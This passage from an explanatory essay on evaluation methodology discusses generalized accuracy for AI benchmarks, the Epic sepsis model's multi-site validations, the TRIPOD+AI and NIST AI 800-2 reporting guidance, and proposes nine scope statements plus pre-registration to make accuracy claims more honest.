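where $p_{ij}$ is the chance that model $i$ answers question $j$ correctly, $\theta_i$ is the model's ability and $u_j$ is how easy the question is. This is the additive model again, with log odds in place of scores. The method is "mixed" because it treats the AI models as the particular ones of interest, and the questions as draws from a population whose spread, $\sigma^2$, it estimates. *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (2026) uses a model of this kind to compare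 six versions of Google's Gemini on 428 items, with an extra term for the difficulty of each of nine subtests.

Suppose a model has an ability of 1.5. Its chance of success is 82% on an average question ($u_j = 0$), 38% on a question 2 units harder, and 97% on one 2 units easier. Its generalized accuracy is its average chance of success over the whole population of questions. If $\sigma = 2$, this is about 72%, ten points below the figure for an average question, because harder questions lower the chance of success more than easier ones raise it.

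Keller and colleagues tried the method on simulated data and on the scores of 22 leading language models on three tests: GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (general knowledge in several languages). On GPQA-Diamond, the GLMM's accuracy estimates were similar to the plain averages, and its margins of error for generalized accuracy were narrower. The narrower margins depend on extra assumptions, such as the bell-shaped distribution of difficulty in the formula above. That formula also assumes that a question that is hard for one model is hard for all of them. This assumption fails for any questions that only some of the models were trained on, though the fitted model can help an evaluator notice such cases.

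On GPQA-Diamond, the difficulty levels that the question writers assigned were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the 22 models. A developer who reports accuracy on "expert-level questions" is therefore using a category that may mean little for AI models. But chemistry questions were clearly harder than physics or biology questions, so readers learn more from a report that gives the share of questions in each subject.

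The other finding comes from splitting the variance into two parts, between questions and between repeated runs of the same question. A set of models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about small tables of data ("Penguins in a Table") and one on whether arguments are logically valid ("Formal Fallacies"). Compared with the logic problems, the table problems showed more variance between questions and less between repeated runs. To get a more precise figure, a tester would therefore do better to write more questions for the table problems, while extra runs of the existing questions would help more on the logic problems.

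### Questions that nobody sampled

Both margins for generalized accuracy assume that the test questions are like a random sample from the population. The questions in the Metaculus spring tournament were close to one, but most benchmarks consist of questions that somebody wrote or collected because they seemed suitable. For such a benchmark, the "similar" questions in the definition of generalized accuracy are those the same process would have produced, so the evaluator has to describe that process.

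A chemistry test from autumn 2026 shows how easily a score on a test's questions can be reported as a score on all questions of that kind. Scale AI, a data and testing company, built DualChem with the NIST centre that produced AI 800-3. The centre has since changed its name from CAISI to CAISSI. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, the company said that models are generally 50% accurate on chemistry questions with both good and dangerous uses, and that the best reach about 67%. The test has 600 questions that experts curated. If they were a random sample of such questions, the 67% would be accurate to within about 4 points. But nobody has a list of all the chemistry questions with dangerous uses to sample from. The questions people put to chatbots may also be vaguer and easier than the ones experts select, and the 4-point margin doesn't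 account for that difference because it covers only random sampling error.

In July 2026 NIST announced a testing programme that uses data that model developers can't see, which makes it harder for models to score well from memory. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports that researchers and other experts may contribute the datasets. The questions will then reflect who decides to contribute, so the programme will still need to describe what each dataset represents, even though the data is secret.

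The GLMM also generalizes only over questions. It estimates a separate ability for each of the 22 models, so it provides no estimate for any other model, including later versions of those 22.

### The Epic sepsis model

Hospitals have already had this problem with a prediction model in daily use. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and treatment works better when it starts early. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells software for patient records, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In 2021 researchers tested it independently and got an AUROC of 0.63, not far above the 0.5 that guessing gives. At the alert threshold they used, the model caught 33% of sepsis cases, and 12% of its alerts were correct. *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*, a review of such tools, describes this accuracy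 as lower than earlier reports had suggested. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83 across several outside tests, which is from slightly worse than guessing to fairly good.

Epic released a second version in 2022 and reported an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. They set the alert threshold at each one so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases:

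| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that triggers an alert | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

This time the model performed in line with the developer's figures, and at two sites it did better. At every site it also beat the first version, which scored 0.65 to 0.84 in the same study. But each health system had tuned the second version on its own past patients before using it, so the results apply to the locally tuned model and don't show how well it would do at a hospital that skipped the tuning.

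The AUROC carried over much better than what a doctor would notice, such as how many alerts there are and how many are false. A hospital in Oregon that copied Michigan's threshold of 14 would get far more alerts than it expected. MetroHealth has the best AUROC of the four, but a larger share of its alerts are false than in Oregon because sepsis is less common at MetroHealth. If its sepsis rate rose to Oregon's while the model's error rates stayed the same, about half of its alerts would be right instead of a fifth.

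The last row of the table concerns exclusions. On Epic's advice, the test ignored scores from the first hour of a visit when the patient had no blood count yet, so it also excluded patients who met the definition of sepsis in that hour. At Michigan this removed 30% of the sepsis cases. An administrator who reads that the model "catches 60% of sepsis cases" would need to know about the exclusion to work out that, if the model gave no warning for the excluded cases, it caught only about 42% of all sepsis cases at Michigan.

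### What the definition and the patient mix can change

The accuracy figure also depends on what counts as sepsis. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the second version on 198,494 visits to a group of Massachusetts hospitals and scored the same predictions against three official definitions. The AUROCs were 0.85, 0.89 and 0.94, a range nearly as wide as the one across Wong and colleagues' four health systems.

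Under the sepsis definition the hospitals had used to train the model, the overall AUROC was 0.89. It was 0.75 for patients admitted through the emergency department, who accounted for about three quarters of the sepsis cases. The overall figure is higher because 68% of visits ended with the patient going home from the emergency department, and the model can fairly easily score those patients lower than someone with sepsis. The 0.75 is more relevant to a doctor deciding which admitted patients to watch closely.

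Reporting accuracy by subgroup reveals such differences only if the report covers the right subgroups. The AUROC ranged from 0.88 to 0.90 across academic, community and small rural hospitals, and from 0.88 to 0.92 across racial groups. A report with only those breakdowns would have made the model look equally good for everyone.

The model's scores may also reflect doctors' suspicions. If a doctor orders a test because a patient looks septic, the order is already in the record, and a high score after that adds little. When Dutta and colleagues kept only the predictions made before the first order for a lactate test, a common step when doctors suspect sepsis, the AUROC fell to 0.75. Wong and colleagues did a similar check with the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, and found a drop of only 0.01 to 0.03. The studies handled the timing differently, so it isn't clear how much the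 model depends on doctors' suspicions.

*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster and colleagues, 2023) argues from cases like this that patients differ between places, that hospitals measure things differently, and that both change over time. It concludes that a successful test shows a model worked at that place and time, and that researchers should stop calling models "validated" as if that were permanent. The two sepsis studies illustrate the first two reasons well. They are weaker evidence for the third, since Dutta and colleagues looked for a week-to-week decline and found none, although they followed the model for less than six months.

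Van Calster and colleagues favour testing a model repeatedly and in many places, which shows how much its accuracy varies. Knowing that a model scored between 0.82 and 0.92 at four health systems gives a better idea of what to expect at a fifth than a single figure does, however precise.

### TRIPOD+AI

Both sepsis studies follow TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 reporting guideline for studies that develop or test clinical prediction models. Researchers who follow it state where and when they collected the data, what kind of hospital or clinic it came from, which patients were eligible, and how they defined the outcome. Those testing an existing model also describe how the setting, patients and outcome differ from those in the data used to develop it. All report accuracy with margins of error, including for important subgroups of patients, and, if they compared hospitals, how accuracy differed between them.

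The guideline covers only reporting, so a study can follow it fully and still conclude that a model is poor. A hospital still has to judge whether its own patients are similar enough to those in the study, but a report that follows the guideline gives it the information to do so, and readers can see at once if something is missing. AI evaluators could adopt most of the guideline by replacing patients with questions and hospitals with agents.

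### NIST AI 800-2 and its critics

NIST's other document, the voluntary guidance AI 800-2, is a step in that direction. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft on 30 January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. The guidance still appears to be a draft, and other evaluation bodies were citing that draft in July.

Under the draft described in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026), evaluators should state what they want to measure and how people will use the result. They should document what each benchmark measures, and whether that is the intended ability or a proxy for it. They should also report margins of error and make qualified claims that don't extend beyond what the benchmark covers. The last recommendation is the closest the draft comes to a scope statement, but a developer could meet the "qualified" requirement by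 writing "Our model may be the best at coding", which doesn't state a scope.

Commenters asked for several additions:

- Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) wants evaluators to run each task several times and report how consistent the agent is. An agent that succeeds on the same 70% of tasks every time is easier to use safely than one that succeeds 70% of the time on each, because its users can learn which tasks to keep away from it. The two have the same accuracy and differ in the variance components above. The researchers also want tests with reworded instructions, and reports on the worst failures as well as the average.
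- NFHA's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), from the National Fair Housing Alliance and 17 other civil rights and civil society groups, asks for separate results by race, sex, disability and other legally protected characteristics when an AI system is used in fields such as housing or lending. It also asks for monitoring after deployment. When the alliance tested how language models recommend homes, one of the risks it identified was that the company behind the AI judge might withdraw it, which would break the test.
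- The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) points out that insurers and regulators are starting to rely on evaluation results, and asks NIST to recognize readers without technical training.

The evidence from the earlier cases seems to support the requests for subgroup results and repeated runs. WebJudge's average agreement with people was about the same for two agents, but it marked their failures as successes at very different rates. The Princeton researchers tested 14 models and report that newer ones were much more accurate but only slightly more reliable. If that holds more widely, a rise in accuracy is weak evidence that an agent has become safe to leave unsupervised.

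In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine national governments and the European Union, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. This guidance builds on NIST's draft but is more specific about scope. It recommends that evaluators state what the test covers and what it excludes. They should also record the model version, the settings, and the company that hosts the model, since the same model can perform differently on different hosts. They should adjust their prompts on one set of questions and report results on another.

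The same document notes a legal counterpart in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. An appendix to the code's safety and security chapter requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. External validity, or transfer, means that results under test conditions also hold in the real world. This requirement is stricter than a scope statement because the developer has to give evidence that the result carries over, not just describe the test. But nobody can show that a result holds in the real world in general, so the developer would first need something like a scope statement to specify which uses, users and period the result is for.

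### Nine statements

Combining the medical guideline with the problems in the earlier cases gives a fairly short list:

| Statement | What the report should give | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Target population | The questions, agents and users for which the figure should hold | DualChem's 600 curated questions may differ from what chemists ask |
| Selection rule | Who picked the questions and agents, and how | Metaculus drew its shared questions nearly at random, and most benchmarks don't |
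| Exclusions | What the test left out, and how much | The sepsis test left out 30% of Michigan's cases |
| Agents and versions | The exact model, settings and host, and for an evaluator the agents it scored | WebJudge passed 16% of weaker agents' failures and 37% of Operator's |
| Comparison group | Who they were, how many, and under what conditions they worked | ForecastBench's superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024 |
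| Information given | What the predictor could see | Most AI forecasters on ForecastBench did no better than the price in their prompt |
| Dates | When the questions opened, when the test ran, and the model's training cutoff | Without search, the AIA Forecaster was far worse on questions long after its cutoff |
| Variation across subgroups | Results for the kinds of question, agent or person that users care about | The sepsis model scored 0.89 overall and 0.75 for patients admitted from the emergency department |
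| When to re-test | The date or event after which readers should stop relying on the figure | A judge's error rates can change with the next generation of agents |

The first statement is the hardest to write because it is a prediction, while the next six describe what happened. A developer who tested a model on school arithmetic can list the questions, dates and settings, but must still decide whether to claim anything about how the model would perform at accountancy. Readers can use the other statements to judge whether such a claim is reasonable. The entry on subgroups gives the strongest support, because a figure that barely changes across many kinds of question is more likely to hold for a new kind.

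The last statement needs to specify when to repeat the check, for example "Repeat this check when the agent's success rate rises by ten points, or when the judge's developer changes the model." A warning that "results may change over time" is true of everything, so users can't tell from it when a new check is due.

### The parity claim with its scope

The Forecasting Research Institute's claim of July 2026, that AI models have probably reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench, already has more qualifications than most. With all nine statements, it might read:

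> As of July 2026, the scores of four AI systems on ForecastBench (one from Cassi AI, two from xAI and one from Google DeepMind) were not clearly different, after an adjustment for question difficulty, from those of the median forecasts of 39 superforecasters, who answered 200 earlier questions in July 2024. The comparison covers yes-or-no questions that ForecastBench's software took in equal parts from four forecasting platforms and five public data sources, and it leaves out questions about combinations of events. Both groups could see a market price on market questions. On those questions, only Cassi's system ranked higher than the superforecasters, and the test could miss a gap of about 0.02 in Brier score. This comparison should stand only until both groups have answered the same questions, which the institute plans for autumn 2026.

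Nearly everything in this sentence was public in July, although some of it was in the method papers and the leaderboard rather than the announcement. The main addition is the size of the gap the test could miss. The sentence still has no results by topic, so a reader who cares about wars or elections can't tell whether parity holds on those topics.

The target population in the sentence is deliberately limited to questions that the same software would pick. An institute that wanted to claim parity for "geopolitical forecasting" would have to argue that its questions represent the ones governments ask, which Good Judgment disputes.

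### Cost, length and flattering choices

The full sentence can go in the body of the report, with a shorter one at the top, because readers may skip a sentence of over 120 words and a journalist would cut it to "AI matches superforecasters". The shorter one could be: "Four AI systems scored about as well on recent ForecastBench questions as superforecasters did on different questions in 2024." This 19-word version keeps the two facts that most affect the interpretation. Medical abstracts show that this is practical. For example, Wong and colleagues give the number of visits, the number of health systems, the range of the AUROC and a warning about false alarms in a single sentence.

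Some of these statements cost more to produce than others. A developer already knows the selection rule, the exclusions, the versions, the information given and the dates, so writing them down takes about an hour. Subgroup results can be expensive. Measuring an accuracy of around 80% to within 5 points takes about 250 questions, so ten subgroups need about 2,500. That is cheap for a multiple-choice test, but it may be too expensive for tasks that take an agent several hours or need human experts to check the answers. The international network leaves open which practices evaluators with little money should put first. A reasonable minimum would be to name the subgroups that the test didn't cover well enough, which requires no extra testing and stops readers from assuming that the average applies to those subgroups.

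The most difficult objection to scope statements is that they let developers choose a class of questions on which their model scores well. Suppose a model is 80% accurate on each of 20 subjects, and its developer tests it with 50 questions on each. By luck alone, the best of the 20 results will be around 90%. The developer can then publish a report on that subject alone, correctly stating the population, the dates and how the questions were selected. Every statement in the report would be true, but the accuracy figure would be about 10 points too high. The detailed scope might even make the report more convincing. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) warns that governments risk relying on such selectively reported information.

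The usual remedy is pre-registration, in which researchers publish the population, the questions and the analysis before they see any results, so that luck can't influence the choice. The international network calls this best practice for AI evaluations, and describes it as documenting and approving the experiments, and even a draft of the report, before starting work with the model. In the example, a developer who had named one subject in advance would get 80% on average. If the developer had registered all 20 subjects, readers could see that the 90% was the best of 20 results and discount it.

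Pre-registration works less well for AI tests than for medical trials. A trial needs patients, who are hard to recruit in secret. A developer can run a model on a public benchmark overnight, look at the scores, and then register a plan to run it again. Even an honest developer knows roughly what its model is good at. Pre-registration prevents a developer from choosing a class because of lucky scores in the reported run, but a developer that chose coding because its model is good at coding will still get a high and reproducible score.

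Pre-registration is therefore more convincing when someone other than the developer picks the reference class, or when the questions don't exist yet. Forecasting tournaments meet the second condition automatically. NIST's programme with secret data could meet the first if NIST publishes the results for every dataset, not only the ones a developer likes. A large customer could also meet the first condition alone, by using its own work as the reference class. It would write down which questions it needs answered, draw a random hundred from its records, and ask each supplier to run the same version of its model on them.
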